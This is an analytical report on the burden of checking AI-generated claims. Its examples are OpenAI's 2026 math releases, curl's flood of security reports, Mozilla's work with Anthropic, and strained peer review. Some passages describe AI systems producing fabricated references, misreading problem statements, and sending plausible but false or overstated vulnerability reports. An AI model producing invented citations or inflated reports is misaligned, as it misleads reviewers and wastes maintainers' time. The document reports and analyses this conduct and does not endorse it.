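The Erdős sweep used a system from December 2025, and the second round of First Proof tested models from May 2026. Newer systems do better. In October, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems using newer models, and each of the ten was solved by at least one system. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the June and October scores into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

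Citations have improved, but they still create work. First Proof reports that in October the referees found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. Older models and some newer ones remain far behind. Humanize, a harness built on the publicly downloadable model Kimi K3, submitted proofs with major errors on every problem.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz, working without web search, produced passing answers to all ten June problems, including the geometry problem that every system had failed in June. Nine were full solutions. The tenth was a partial answer to problem 3, which counted as a pass because the referees had accepted a partial answer in June.

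Open problems are still much harder for AI. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom selected 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. Five AI models tried to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent and the other four solved none. Lean rejected the failed proofs automatically, so mathematicians did not have to read them. OpenAI has had more success with a wider choice of problems. It released ten results in August, then published results on 372 of about 4,000 problems in October. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted three withdrawals in the first four days.

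## OpenAI's 2026 mathematics releases: mostly correct claims that were still costly to absorb

In First Proof's June round, referees failed more than half of the proofs they read. OpenAI's own releases in August and October 2026 seem to contain far fewer wrong proofs, and a computer has checked every step of many of the proofs. Many mathematicians still objected to the releases. A correct proof can be very hard to follow and can fail to credit the people whose ideas it uses, so readers may need weeks to work through it even when they don't doubt the answer.

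### Ten results in August

In August OpenAI published solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing open problems in areas from sphere packing to quantum complexity. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an early version of GPT-6 Astra found the arguments using about $2,000 of computing, or $200 per problem. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs. It did not say how many other problems the model had tried, so readers could not calculate its success rate.

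The Lean proofs left little doubt about correctness, but they did not settle who deserved credit for the ideas. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration signed in September by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticises AI companies in general for often announcing solutions in a rush, leaving no time to cite earlier work, isolate the new ideas or write the proof up properly. In its August announcement, OpenAI discussed attribution only between people and machines, arguing that humans should not claim authorship of a proof that an AI system had generated. The medallists were concerned about credit for the mathematicians whose earlier ideas the system had used.

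Missing citations also make a proof slower to read, because a reader who doesn't know which parts are standard has to study all of it to find the new part. Lean can't help with this because it doesn't record who first thought of each step.

### The October release in numbers

On 28 August OpenAI began training a new model. By 21 September the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, at a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure of about 4,000 problems attempted. The other figures in the table come from Leech and colleagues, who wrote four days after the release.

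| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | about 4,000 | |
| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9% of those attempted |
| Presented as fully solved | about 234 | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved in special cases | about 100 | 27% of the 372 |
| With a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% of the 372 |
| Manuscripts withdrawn by 10 October | 3 | 0.4% of the 722 |
| Other proofs repaired by 10 October | 14 | 1.9% of the 722 |

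*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) counts 162 machine-verified papers, only 22 percent of the manuscripts. The two figures are compatible because OpenAI published about two manuscripts per problem.

A sender with a 9 percent success rate can still publish almost entirely correct results if it withholds its failures. OpenAI published roughly one result for every ten failures it withheld. If it had posted an attempt at every problem, mathematicians would have faced a set of papers much more like First Proof's weaker entries, and far more of them.

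### How many of the October claims are right

OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. If all the other manuscripts are correct, the release's precision is 99.6 percent. If the 14 repaired proofs also count as wrong, since they were wrong when OpenAI posted them, it is 97.6 percent.

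Both figures are best read as upper limits, since four days is not long enough for people to read 722 research papers. OpenAI warned in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). The error rate implied by the corrections depends on how many manuscripts people had checked by then. If careful readers had checked a tenth of them and found all 17 faults there, 24 percent of the manuscripts they read would have a fault and 4 percent would have a fatal one. If they had checked half, the figures would be 5 percent and 1 percent.

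More than nine in ten of the manuscripts are probably correct or easily repaired, but the share that were correct as first posted could be anywhere from about three-quarters to 98 percent. These estimates assume that the unread manuscripts are no worse than the others. They may well be worse, because people start with the famous problems, which OpenAI had every reason to check most carefully. The results with Lean proofs are the safest, although as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that their formal statements match the original problems. Nie and colleagues ran their verifier, OSVerify, on 11 OpenAI preprints, which is too few to narrow the range much.

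The manuscripts also depend on one another. One of the most important settles Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether a single algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the release. If each of the three papers has a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the final theorem's proof has only about an 86 percent chance of being right. Even when each manuscript is likely to be correct, there can therefore be considerable doubt about theorems that depend on several of them.

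### Why higher precision would have helped little

By the break-even rule, a proof with probability *p* of being right is worth reading if understanding a correct proof is worth more than *d*/*p*, where *d* is the cost of the time spent understanding it. At the earlier rate of $1,000 a day, *d* is $20,000 for a proof that takes twenty days to understand.

| Precision | Understanding must be worth at least | If reading took half as long |
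|---|---|---|
| 50% | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| 95% | $21,100 | $10,500 |
| 100% | $20,000 | $10,000 |

Raising precision from 50 to 95 percent nearly halves the value a proof must offer to be worth checking. Going from 95 percent to certainty lowers that threshold by only another 5 percent, whereas halving the reading time would halve it again. A laboratory that is already mostly right can help readers much more by explaining its claims better than by removing the last few errors.

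Twenty days is a reasonable guess. The longest-awaited number theory result in the October release is 199 pages long, and someone who gets through twelve pages a day would need about 17 days. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for an average result in the release cost $100 to $1,000.

Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, explains that reading takes so long because current models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. They often produce "cryptic, messy, ad hoc" arguments full of elaborate calculations and needless complications. Cohn calls the result "math slop", but accepts that it may be correct and even contain important new ideas. Human work often goes through a similar stage, but people usually try to improve it. Readers who clean up someone else's proof also get less credit than the person who found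 it, even if they understand it better. Cohn expects this to change, perhaps quickly.

### How experts chose what to read

Since nobody could read everything, specialists made lists. *OpenAI Math Collection*, on the website of the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, selects 188 of the manuscripts, mainly in theoretical computer science and combinatorics. It groups them into 103 sets by problem and puts a badge on each set that has a Lean proof. A reader can use the subject to guess what a result is worth and the badge to guess how much checking remains, which is most of the information needed to apply the break-even rule.

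The first entry is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that even a rough solution to a certain kind of constraint puzzle is hard to compute. Computer scientists had spent two decades proving theorems that assume the conjecture, many of which show that a known approximation method is the best possible. A proof makes all of these theorems unconditional. Researchers who work on approximation algorithms can use that information without reading the proof.

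Number theorists looked first at the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that the important zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, all have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had never excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width beside that line. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library, so people could quickly see what the computer had checked. On 19 October, thirteen days after the release, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through the proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

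The choice is understandable, because few results in the release were as important and a formal proof had already removed most of the risk of wasted effort. But the same reasoning favors skipping the many papers that are probably right, moderately interesting and slow to read. Most of them may go unread for years, or forever.

### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded the October theorem, because it rules out every nontrivial zero off the critical line, not only those with real part above 7/8. What the experts had learned about the October proof's method was still valuable, since its new sieve, for example, may be useful for other problems.

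Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a four-page note with the Lean files and no written proof. Fukui reports that Alpöge had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument and thought it wrong to post an enormous document that nobody could read. He had tried to produce a readable version, but Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, writes that it passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". At twelve pages a day, one person would need 57 years to read it.

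Checking the proof was quick by comparison. Andrew Sutherland, the editor-in-chief of a number theory journal, compiled all 175,187 files and ran an independently written checker on the result. Several other checkers also accepted the proof, and two of them have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. This answers much of DeMillo and Lipton's worry that a proof checker is just another piece of software with bugs in it. They also predicted that formal provers would always report failure on truly interesting theorems, to which the Riemann hypothesis is a clear counterexample.

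Mathematicians have been slower to understand the proof. On 25 November, five days after the release, a rewritten version of 112,827 lines appeared, about 150 times shorter than the original. By the end of the month there was also a 265-page guide to the argument, but it assumes thirteen hypotheses without proof. AI agents had written a section-by-section reading of the short version, which no human had refereed. Fukui concludes that mathematicians have not yet accepted the proof in the fuller sense of having read and absorbed it.

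The speed of that first reduction suggests that experts should sometimes wait. Anyone who started studying the original files on the first day would have seen a far shorter version by the end of the week. If AI systems keep getting better at simplifying proofs, *d* will fall on its own, and a claim that isn't worth reading now may be worth reading in a year. The drawback of waiting is that the first people to understand a method get the best chance to use it, though this drawback is probably small for most of the 372 results in the October release.

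### Who should do the explaining

Before its October release, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. They set up an independent group instead, with OpenAI's agreement. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and has nine unpaid members. It asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies.

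AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (29 September 2026) applies the usual customs of posting a preprint, submitting to a journal and giving talks to any proof that a mathematician fully understands and takes responsibility for. If nobody understands the proof yet, the laboratory should do as much as it can to help readers before release. It should search the literature and cite the papers that introduced each idea, even where its model found the idea independently. It should also have a model rewrite the proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements.

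One reason to ask the laboratory to trace where a paper's ideas come from is that it could do the search once for all readers. If fifty mathematicians each spend two hours on it, that takes 100 hours in total. AGMAI recognises that current models may not reach the standard of a careful human author, and asks laboratories to pay for the remaining work. Existing nonprofit institutions would decide who gets the money, so that the laboratories don't direct the research.

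OpenAI said that it had drawn on this advice. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and the count by Leech and colleagues show how much of the advice the company followed.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Testing continues, and OpenAI calls it important |
| Use a repository that no AI laboratory controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code; it is exploring alternatives |
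| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | For 10 results |
| Provide formal proofs as far as possible | Complete for 42% of results |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 attempted |
| Fund the work of understanding | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The number of attempts was a real improvement on August, but other mathematicians were much less satisfied. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objects that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", and accuses OpenAI of ignoring the central premise of AGMAI's advice, the request to stop such testing. AGMAI opened with that request but wrote the rest of its advice assuming the testing would continue. Its first principle is that laboratories should release significant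 results responsibly and as soon as possible, which OpenAI could hardly have done while keeping the proofs secret.

DeMillo and Lipton would leave it entirely to the producer to show that a proof deserves attention. They argue that nobody is obliged to read a proof just because it has been posted online. The American Mathematical Society accepts nearly all reasonable abstracts for its meetings, so they propose that an AI company pick one theorem and send a person to explain it and answer questions. A company that presented bad results would damage its reputation. This works like the deposit discussed earlier, because the sender puts something at risk with each claim.

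The test would also have excluded the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge had not mastered the argument in November, so he could not have defended it in front of an audience, but the proof was correct and almost nobody would have wanted him to withhold it. Requiring a talk makes sense when a claim needs an expert's attention, but not when a computer can check it.

Someone still has to explain the proofs that companies cannot explain, and academic careers offer little reward for that work. The economist Robin Hanson suggested giving status, pay and promotions to people who explain AI proofs, then withdrew the idea within hours. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), he had decided that mathematicians agree on how to judge proofs but on little else, so they would struggle to judge who had explained one well. This seems too pessimistic, since mathematicians already judge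 textbooks, lectures and survey articles, though less consistently than theorems. Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard in late October, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities reward more kinds of scholarly work.

### Answers or understanding

Most people in this dispute accept that many of the proofs are right and that most are hard to read, but they disagree about what a mathematical claim is for.

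Cohn holds that a solution's main value is the insight it gives, and that an impenetrable solution "is barely progress at all". Cohn sees open problems as invitations to explore a subject, and thinks those who solve them owe the community an explanation. Cohn's example is Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, posted in 2012. Even if the proof is valid, it has had little effect because other mathematicians could not fully understand it. The Fields medallists add that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, so people could treat a solution as a proxy for understanding. AI systems can now produce the solution without anyone gaining the understanding, much as they can produce polished prose without the care that used to go with it.

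However, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote about the October results in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), and the mathematician András Juhász value public solutions whoever finds them. In May OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points in the plane. By August the company could list five later papers by other researchers that built on the disproof, including one that refutes another well-known conjecture. This is good evidence that answers can be useful, so DeMillo and Lipton's claim that a manuscript is useful only if a graduate student can extract a new way of thinking from it is too strong.

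Which side is right seems to depend on the problem. Computer scientists had worked out much of what would follow from the Unique Games Conjecture before it was proved, so the answer was valuable immediately. Someone deciding whether to spend a year looking for a better algorithm would very much want to know whether one can exist, even though DeMillo and Lipton are correct to reply that a theorem conditional on a conjecture is valid whether or not the conjecture is true. When mathematicians posed a problem mainly because they expected its solution to teach them something, learning only that the statement is true is much less valuable.

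The two views also lead to different thresholds for accuracy. If the value lies in the answer, an expert can use it as soon as a computer accepts the proof, and checking takes so little effort that even a low share of correct claims is good enough. If the value lies in understanding, experts also have to spend weeks reading, and most of the October manuscripts would not be worth opening even if all of them were correct.

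Neither threshold accounts for the harm that claims may do when experts ignore them. The break-even rule assumes that an expert loses nothing by ignoring a claim, but the medallists fear that mass-produced answers could "destroy fertile ground" even if nobody reads them. Supervisors give students problems partly to develop their skills, and a student may not want to spend three years on a question that a machine has already answered. The damage is hard to measure and may be modest. Mathematicians have often kept working on solved problems, and DeMillo and Lipton recall that Selberg and Erdős won great admiration for an elementary proof of the prime number theorem about fifty years after the first proof.

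Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, thinks that mathematicians should decide what they want from mathematics and value proofs accordingly. Braverman writes that if someone invented alchemy, nobody would blame appraisers for lowering the value of gold. In the break-even rule, *V* for one more correct proof falls as proofs become abundant, while the time needed to understand it stays the same. It is then sensible for experts to be pickier about which correct proofs they read.

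## Security reports and paper submissions: what happens when anyone can send claims

Before its October release, OpenAI withheld its attempts at about nine in ten of the problems it had tried, so mathematicians never had to read most of its failures. Software projects and scientific journals can't rely on senders to do this, because they accept claims from almost anyone and most senders lose little by being wrong.

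One of the most detailed public records of such a channel comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project almost thirty years ago and works on it full-time, often publishes figures on the security reports it receives. Stenberg (2026) estimates in *The pressure* that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, so a serious flaw in it could affect a great many people.

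### When 15 percent was good enough

In April 2019 curl began paying a *bug bounty*, a reward for each confirmed security flaw. Rewards ranged from about $500 for a minor flaw to almost $5,000 for a serious one. Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024) covers the 477 reports that arrived over the next five and a half years. Of these, 73 described real *vulnerabilities*, flaws an attacker could use, and 92 described bugs that did not affect security. Another 311 described no fault, and the team was still assessing the last one.

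Precision was therefore 15 percent if only vulnerabilities count as correct, and 35 percent if ordinary bugs count too. Coverity's customers would have abandoned a tool with that record, but Stenberg called the bounty "an absolute and undisputed success". Fewer than two reports arrived each week, and the team could dismiss most of the bad ones within minutes.

The worst reports were the quickest to reject, so a large share of rubbish did little harm. Stenberg already saw that a person or an AI system could take up far more of the team's time with a long, plausible-looking report about a flaw that did not exist.

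### Twice as many reports, a third of the precision

The number of reports rose from 86 in 2024 to 181 in 2025, according to Stenberg's weekly email of January 2, 2026. Fewer of them were right. Stenberg (2025) reported in *Death by a thousand slops* that by early July 2025, only about 5 percent of that year's reports had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. About 20 percent were "AI slop", his term for worthless reports obviously written by AI.

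Obvious slop explains only a small part of the fall. If the team had removed all of it without losing any real vulnerabilities, precision would have risen from 5 percent to just over 6. Most of the wrong reports did not look machine-made, although Stenberg suspected that AI had helped with many of them. Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would have helped little unless it also caught these less obvious reports.

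Each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for thirty minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. At a precision of 5 percent, the team would spend 30 to 240 person-hours on reports for every vulnerability it found. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, and a single bad report could take all of it.

At six person-hours per report and $150 an hour, the rate used earlier for a programmer, checking each report would cost $900 and finding each vulnerability would cost $18,000. The average reward up to October 2024 was $1,220. Checking reports was therefore the bounty's main cost, and most of that work never appeared in its accounts.

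In the same year, the team willingly worked through a much longer list of doubtful claims. Two companies that use AI to analyse code, ZeroPath and Aisle, sent 809 potential issues, and about 15 percent led to fixes, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 17, 2025. By December the team had fixed several hundred bugs that the two companies' tools had found (Stenberg, 2025, *A curl 2025 review*). The 15 percent is not directly comparable with the 5 percent for bounty reports, because it includes ordinary bugs. The way the claims arrived probably mattered too, because the team could work through a list of "potential issues" at its own pace and ask the companies to improve their tools, whereas it had to respond immediately to a supposed security emergency from a stranger.

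### Why the penalties did not work

Stenberg tried several ways to make people check their reports before sending them. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, describes a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Stenberg also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming discouraged some people but didn't stop the flood of reports.

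HackerOne, the website through which curl received its reports, lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report as groundless. Penalties like this matter little to someone with a new account, so they mainly affect experienced users, who have a reputation to lose and are already the most likely to be careful.

A refundable fee would have given even newcomers something to lose. Stenberg thought it would slow the flow of reports but considered it hostile for a project that wants to be open to everybody. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect one. He also noted that many reporters seemed to believe they were helping. As with the senders of worthless proofs discussed earlier, a fee deters such people only if they realise they may be wrong.

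At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying bounties. It left HackerOne for GitHub, found GitHub's system inadequate, and returned in March. By then the slop had almost disappeared, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The number of reports, however, rose to about double the 2025 rate. When Stenberg asked other projects whether they had seen the same change, people from 27 of them, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had. His poll was informal, but it suggests that better AI tools did more than the end of curl's bounty to improve the reports.

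### Better reports made more work

The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities returned to 15 or 16 percent in spring 2026, about where it had been before the flood. More of the remaining reports described real bugs. The last column of this table is the yearly number of reports multiplied by their precision.

| Period | Reports per year | Share that were vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per year at that rate |
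|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | about 87 | 15% | 13 |
| 2025 | 181 | about 5% (to early July) | 9 |
| Spring 2026 | at least 365 | 15–16% | at least 55 |

The first and last rows have almost the same precision, but the team in the last row has more than four times as many reports to read. At six person-hours each, 365 reports take about 2,200 hours a year, more than one person's full-time job. On one Thursday in May, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours. In his weekly email of May 18, 2026, Stenberg compared this with two months' worth of reports two years earlier.

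A correct report also takes longer to deal with than an obviously wrong one. After confirming it, the team has to judge how serious the flaw is, write a fix, work out which versions contain it and publish a warning. So if the number of reports stays the same but more of them are correct, the team has more work. In *The pressure*, written when the reports were better than ever, Stenberg describes spending almost all his days on security reports and says his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

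Most of the vulnerabilities were not very important. Curl published no serious ones between October 2023 and autumn 2026. Stenberg complains that AI tools keep trying bizarre combinations of curl's options until something unexpected happens, even if no real application would use that combination. The team discussed dismissing every low-severity flaw. It decided against this because the CVE programme, which assigns public identification numbers to vulnerabilities, lets people appeal, and somebody else could then issue the number. Experts may therefore have to act on a claim that is correct but nearly worthless.

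Duplicates cause a similar problem. When several people run similar models on the same code, they find the same flaws, and the maintainers receive many reports of each one. Every report may be accurate, but the team learns something new only from the first. A project that counts every accurate report as a success will overestimate how much it gains from reading them.

A commenter from HAProxy, another widely used networking program, replied to *High-Quality Chaos* that the new tools were clearing a backlog of bugs, some more than ten years old, and that reports might later become rarer. Stenberg was less sure, because programmers keep adding new flaws as they fix old ones, and the tools keep improving.

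### Closing the channel for a month

In July 2026 the curl project accepted no vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026) recounts that the maintainers felt relief within days and went back to features and repairs they had neglected. None of the project's paying customers reported any harm. One person emailed a report to Stenberg anyway, and he ignored it.

He called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. It saved a good deal of expert time, but any harm it did is harder to measure, because nobody knows which flaws people would have reported in July or whether attackers found any of them. On 15 September, six weeks after the channel reopened, the team received a report of a serious flaw and confirmed it within hours. The same report would have waited a month if it had come at the start of July.

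The project shipped the fix in October, along with fixes for 21 less severe vulnerabilities. The releases Stenberg gives figures for account for more than 60 vulnerabilities between January and mid-October, compared with nine in all of 2025.

On 26 October, curl began asking people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess them. Only serious ones remain private. Stenberg expects each report to take as much work as before but hopes that more people will share it. He accepts that attackers will be able to read about minor flaws slightly earlier. The rule depends on reporters judging severity correctly, but Stenberg considers the risk of a serious flaw being reported in public small because reporters almost never understate severity. They often overstate it, so a label such as "critical" does little to help the team decide what to read first.

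### Evidence that made reports welcome

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a much better experience with one sender. In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search nearly 6,000 Firefox source files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* lists 22 vulnerabilities and 90 other bugs among the results, so all 112 reports described a real fault, but only 20 percent described a vulnerability.

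That 20 percent is only slightly higher than curl's 15 or 16 percent in the same spring, but Mozilla's engineers began making fixes within hours and invited more reports. Having more paid staff than curl must have helped, but Mozilla also credits the minimal test case that came with each report, a small input that reproduces the fault, which let engineers confirm it quickly. Anthropic had reduced the work of checking much more than it had raised the precision.

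Human review mattered most at the beginning. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how three people at Anthropic separately confirmed the first bug before reporting it. Meanwhile, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser, so the senders' own checking was now delaying the reports. After seeing a few more confirmed reports, Mozilla asked for everything in bulk, including crashes that might have nothing to do with security. The early reviews had shown that the source was worth reading, and after that the test cases provided most of the proof for individual claims.

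Mozilla's team told Anthropic that the minimal test cases, detailed demonstrations of the faults, and proposed fixes were especially useful. Stenberg's guide for reporters similarly recommends a self-contained program that reproduces the problem and a patch that corrects it. Even a patch that gets 80 percent of the way helps the team understand the fault.

He also asks that a person write the opening paragraph, explaining in a few sentences what is wrong and what harm it could do. Someone who can't write this paragraph doesn't understand the claim well enough to send it. The requirement takes a reporter a few minutes to meet and would probably stop many people who honestly mistake a model's confidence for evidence.

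A test case can show that a program behaves strangely, but not that the behaviour is a mistake. When Anthropic's model Mythos first scanned curl in May, it reported five vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed one, called another an ordinary bug and rejected three because curl's documentation already described the behaviour, according to Stenberg's account as quoted on the blog mjtsai. Aletheia had made a similar mistake when it misread the terms of Erdős problems and gave correct answers to different questions.

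An expert reviewer on the sender's side does not guarantee high precision either. In June 2026, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week examining curl and produced a list of 22 issues. By Stenberg's weekly email of June 12, the curl team had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability. The team still found the list useful and may have confirmed others later.

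The serious curl flaw in September shows how well a good report can work. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with the company's scanner and sent a complete, reproducible demonstration, which Stenberg called "awesome". Mozilla's view of AI-written reports also changed. Willison (2026), in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, quotes its engineers saying such reports had mostly been unwanted slop only a few months earlier. By May, Mozilla had used Mythos to find and fix hundreds of vulnerabilities. A maintainer who still judged AI reports by their 2025 record would have been badly mistaken.

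### The PHP flaws and the cost of ignoring a true report

Mathematicians can leave a correct proof unread for years without much immediate harm, but an unread security report is more dangerous because attackers may find the same flaw and exploit it. AI makes this more likely, since attackers can run the same tools as the people reporting flaws.

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of AI. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the episode "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory".

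Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attacks were attempted on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and that large-scale activity began shortly after the release. Many servers also run outdated versions of PHP, Arghire notes, and a fix protects a server only once somebody installs it.

PHP's maintainers acted on these reports, so the case shows only how soon harm would have followed if they had ignored a true one. If leaving such a flaw unfixed caused $10 million of damage, which seems a low guess for software on most of the world's websites, and a check cost $900, the break-even precision would be about one in 11,000. The precision of reports to curl was far higher than that even in its worst month.

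But few reports concern flaws of this kind, and reporters' severity labels don't reliably identify the ones that do. Of curl's 477 reports up to October 2024, three described serious vulnerabilities and none described a critical one. If each report had cost $900 to check, finding a serious vulnerability would have cost about $143,000. That would be a bargain for the companies that build curl into billions of devices, but most of them don't pay for the checking. During the July pause, curl kept helping its paying customers, which gave the other companies a reason to buy support contracts, but no new customers signed up.

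The break-even precision is therefore low for the public but much higher for the volunteers who check the reports. Paying more people to check reports would narrow the gap. Stricter filters would protect the volunteers but harm the public whenever they rejected a report like the ones about PHP.

### Why journals know less about precision

The curl team gives nearly every report a verdict, so it can calculate the reports' precision. Journals and conferences mostly can't, because they reject many correct papers for being unoriginal or unsuitable and accept some wrong ones without discovering the errors for years.

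Conferences have much better figures for volume. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 9,467 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. It accepted about 20 percent in 2020 and 25 percent in 2025. The higher acceptance rate does not show that the papers improved, because a conference can decide how many to accept.

An acceptance is also a noisy measure of quality. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 23 percent of these papers, and about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. The experiment predates ChatGPT, so AI did not cause the disagreement. But when reviewers are this inconsistent, it makes sense for an author to send a weak paper to one conference after another, and AI makes weak papers easier to produce.

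*A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) estimated that researchers already spent more than 100 million hours on peer review in 2020. In 2018, Publons, a company that kept records of peer review, surveyed more than 11,000 researchers and found that the median review took five hours. At that rate, three reviews of each paper sent to NeurIPS in 2025 would take about 324,000 hours, or 180 years of full-time work.

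Finding willing reviewers takes time as well. In the submission system that Achim studied, editors sent about 4.5 invitations for each reviewer who accepted in 2024, up from 2.3 in 2018. The increase looks like reviewer fatigue, though poorly chosen invitations may explain some of it. In the Publons survey, the most common reason researchers gave for declining was that the paper was outside their field, followed by being too busy.

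Some reviewers now have AI write their reviews. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, classified 21 percent of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference as fully AI-generated, though detectors make mistakes. An AI-written review can be good, but an author who receives one can't tell whether any expert has read the paper.

None of these figures measures what share of submitted papers are right. Kusumegi and colleagues came closer when they found that complex prose, once a sign of a better paper, had become a sign of a worse one among AI-assisted manuscripts. But that finding is about how well readers can use style to sort papers, not whether the average paper has become better or worse.

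### References that do not exist

A fabricated reference is one of the few faults in a paper that anyone can check quickly. Language models sometimes invent a plausible title and attach it to real authors, and a literature search usually exposes this within minutes. In January 2026 GPTZero, another company that sells detection software, reported 100 fabricated references in 51 of the 4,841 NeurIPS papers it had examined, all of which had passed peer review.

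About 1 percent of the papers therefore contained at least one invented reference that GPTZero could confirm. This figure measures carelessness and is weak evidence about precision. The conference's organisers replied that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. They are right, since a sound experiment can have a faulty bibliography, but an author who did not notice an invented source may also have missed other errors that the model wrote.

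A reference check is a good first filter because it takes little effort. But passing it will probably become a weaker sign of care, as polished prose did, because authors can run the same check before they submit, and a program can correct the bibliography of a paper that nobody has read.

### Limits, fees and endorsements

Several organisations changed their rules in 2025 and 2026 to reduce the number of submissions.

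| Organisation | Rule | What a weak submission now costs its sender |
|---|---|---|
| US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from September 2025 | Six grant applications per lead researcher per year | One of six places |
| arXiv, computer science section, from October 2025 | No review articles or position papers without prior peer review | The time needed to pass peer review first |
| arXiv, from January 2026 | An institutional email address no longer qualifies a new author to submit | The trouble of finding an established author to vouch for them |
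| IJCAI-ECAI, a joint AI conference, for 2026 | $100 per paper, unless none of its authors has another submission | $100 |

The NIH introduced its limit after some researchers had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. Such a limit encourages researchers to hold back weak applications, because sending one may lose them the chance to send a better one. It works only if the organisation knows who the senders are, as the NIH does. curl could not have enforced such a limit on people who can open a new account every day. The NIH also said that only a relatively small share of applications came from people who exceeded six a year, so the limit can't reduce the total by much.

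Anyone can read papers on arXiv, the main repository for preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science, but volunteer moderators look at submissions first. The computer science section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, which are especially easy to produce with language models. arXiv described most of them as little more than annotated bibliographies. A new rule shifts the work of checking review articles from arXiv's moderators to reviewers at journals and conferences, who are also short of time.

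Under the endorsement rule, established authors put their reputation behind newcomers. This fits Kuhle's model, which predicts that readers without time to check papers will trust known authors and ignore unknown ones. The rule may well keep out many bad papers. It will also make submitting harder for capable researchers who know nobody in the field, and arXiv will never see most of the good papers it loses this way.

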